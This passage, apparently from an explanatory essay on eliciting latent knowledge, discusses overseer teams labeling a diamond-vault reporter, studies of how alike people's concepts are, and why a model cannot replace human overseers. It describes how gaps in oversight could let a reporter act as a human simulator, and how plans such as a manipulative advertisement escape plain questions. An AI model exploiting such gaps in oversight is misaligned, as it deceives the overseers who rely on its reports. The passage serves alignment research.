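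A related theorem, in *A Robust Natural Latent Over a Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, allows several sets of predictions. It starts with a linear pool of everyone's probabilities. Suppose that a variable is approximately natural under the pool, and that a small change in the weights doesn't change the size of its error. The variable is then approximately natural under each person's own predictions, with

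error for person j ≤ error under the pool ÷ weight of person j

The guarantee is weakest for the person with the least weight. If A, B and C have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an error of 0.02 bits under the pool means an error of at most 0.04 bits for A, 0.07 for B and 0.10 for C.

This is closer to what a team of overseers needs, because it lets them disagree about how often things happen. But the proof assumes that everyone uses the same rule to infer the variable from the observations. If A and B apply different rules to a returned diamond, the theorem covers each rule separately but doesn't reconcile them, so the project still has to compare their answers.

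### Which words people understand alike

If developers use concrete words to try to avoid some of this testing, they still have to rely on somebody's judgement of which words are concrete. *Beyond concreteness* notes that people agree that "banana" is concrete and "freedom" is abstract, but differ sharply about words in between, such as "game" and "side".

Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, asked 125 people to define nine everyday words in 100 to 150 characters. A language model turned each definition into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The researchers then calculated *sharedness*, which is one minus the average distance between two people's definitions, so identical definitions score 1.

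| | Broad word | Middle | Narrow word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | plant, 0.787 | flower, 0.814 | rose, 0.846 |
| Clothing | clothing, 0.809 | jacket, 0.847 | blazer, 0.833 |
| Games | game, 0.789 | board game, 0.815 | chess, 0.822 |

In every row, people's definitions differed most for the broadest word. This fits the advice to split "kept safe" into narrower questions, although nine words are too few to establish a general rule. People's definitions didn't clearly agree more for natural things than for clothes or games.

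In *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, a follow-up with the same main title, Durstewitz (2026) applied the method to 7,619 words. The data came from a large public collection in which people wrote the first three words that each word brought to mind. Concrete words were only slightly more widely shared. The correlation was 0.166, so concreteness accounts for less than 3% of the variation. Differences in age correlated with differences in associations for 10 of 25 social and political words, including "education" and "society", but the strongest correlation was only about 0.20.

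Expertise can affect how people understand even ordinary words. *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* reports that chemists and laypeople think of water differently. *Alignment Games* (2026) adds that people can seem to refer to the same concept while attaching different properties to it, because they disagree about what causes what or what ought to be the case.

None of this quite measures whether people apply a word to the same things, which is what a labeling project needs to know. Two people may associate "diamond" with weddings and with mines, yet agree about which stones are diamonds. Durstewitz and Buehler did test whether people's definitions predict their choices. Participants saw two descriptions, such as a tall oak in a forest and a small orchid in a pot, and picked the one closer to their idea of a plant. A person's own definition predicted the choice 63.0% of the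 time, and another participant's definition did so 60.6% of the time. When asked again, people made the same choice 89.3% of the time, so the definitions missed most of what guided them. The small gap between the two prediction rates suggests that differences in how people word a definition reveal little about how they apply the word.

### Why a model can't stand in for the overseers

Asking a language model to answer for the whole team would be cheaper than asking every overseer. Durstewitz compared people with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, on 25 sensitive words. For 22 of them, the model's associations were closer to a typical person's than two people's associations were to each other. The model's associations were further away only for "suicide."

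An average of people's answers would produce the same result, so this doesn't show that the model shares human concepts. If people's answers are scattered around a centre, the average squared distance from the centre to a person is half that between two people. A model near the centre can therefore be close to everyone without having any one person's concept. People's answers also varied about 3.4 times as much as the model's. Durstewitz suggests that training on averaged human preferences may have pulled the model towards the middle, much as mixed labels do to a reporter.

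A model used in place of the team would probably let through questions on which real overseers disagree. Newer models may do better, but size alone may not help much. Studdiford (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, found that training to follow instructions was among the best predictors of how closely a model's concepts match people's, while the number of parameters had limited influence.

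### Questions that nobody disputes

The procedure can only detect disagreements within the team. A team of insurers would accept "Was it kept safe?" immediately. If 10% of the people who will rely on the reporter think like the registrar, a random team of five has a 59% chance of including none of them. The team would need 29 people to bring that chance below 5%.

Overseers who agree about familiar cases may also disagree about strange ones. A plan might grind the diamond to powder and leave the powder on the pedestal, or move the vault to another city. The overseers could then disagree about the answers to "Is it in the vault now?" and "Did it leave?" If somebody can describe what such a plan does, the project can stop it and ask the overseers. But the reporter matters most for plans that nobody can follow, and the project can't test its questions on those in advance.

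Plain questions can also miss what people care about most. A plan that leaves the diamond untouched but teaches a future thief how the locks work would pass all three questions about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues give a harder example, in which someone watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer and decides five years later to spend their life making paperclips. Nothing looks wrong on any one day, so plain questions wouldn't reveal the manipulation.

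Christiano and colleagues hope to catch an advertisement that manipulates a person into wanting paperclips by comparing many possible futures. Before seeing any advertisement, the person has no reason to prefer one of these futures over another. If almost every other advertisement leads to a future in which the person doesn't want paperclips, the one exception is suspicious. Christiano and colleagues say making this idea precise involves many complications. Using a team would add another complication, because its members may disagree about which futures look equally good.

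Finally, overseers can agree because they all make the same mistake. Some electronic testers wrongly identify moissanite, a stone that looks like diamond, as diamond. If every guard trusts such a tester, they will all say that the fake on the pedestal is a diamond. These wrong labels would favour a human simulator over a direct translator. Complete descriptions prevent the mistake only if their author knows about moissanite. A gemmologist who checked a few of the staged cases could find the problem, even though the guards all agreed.
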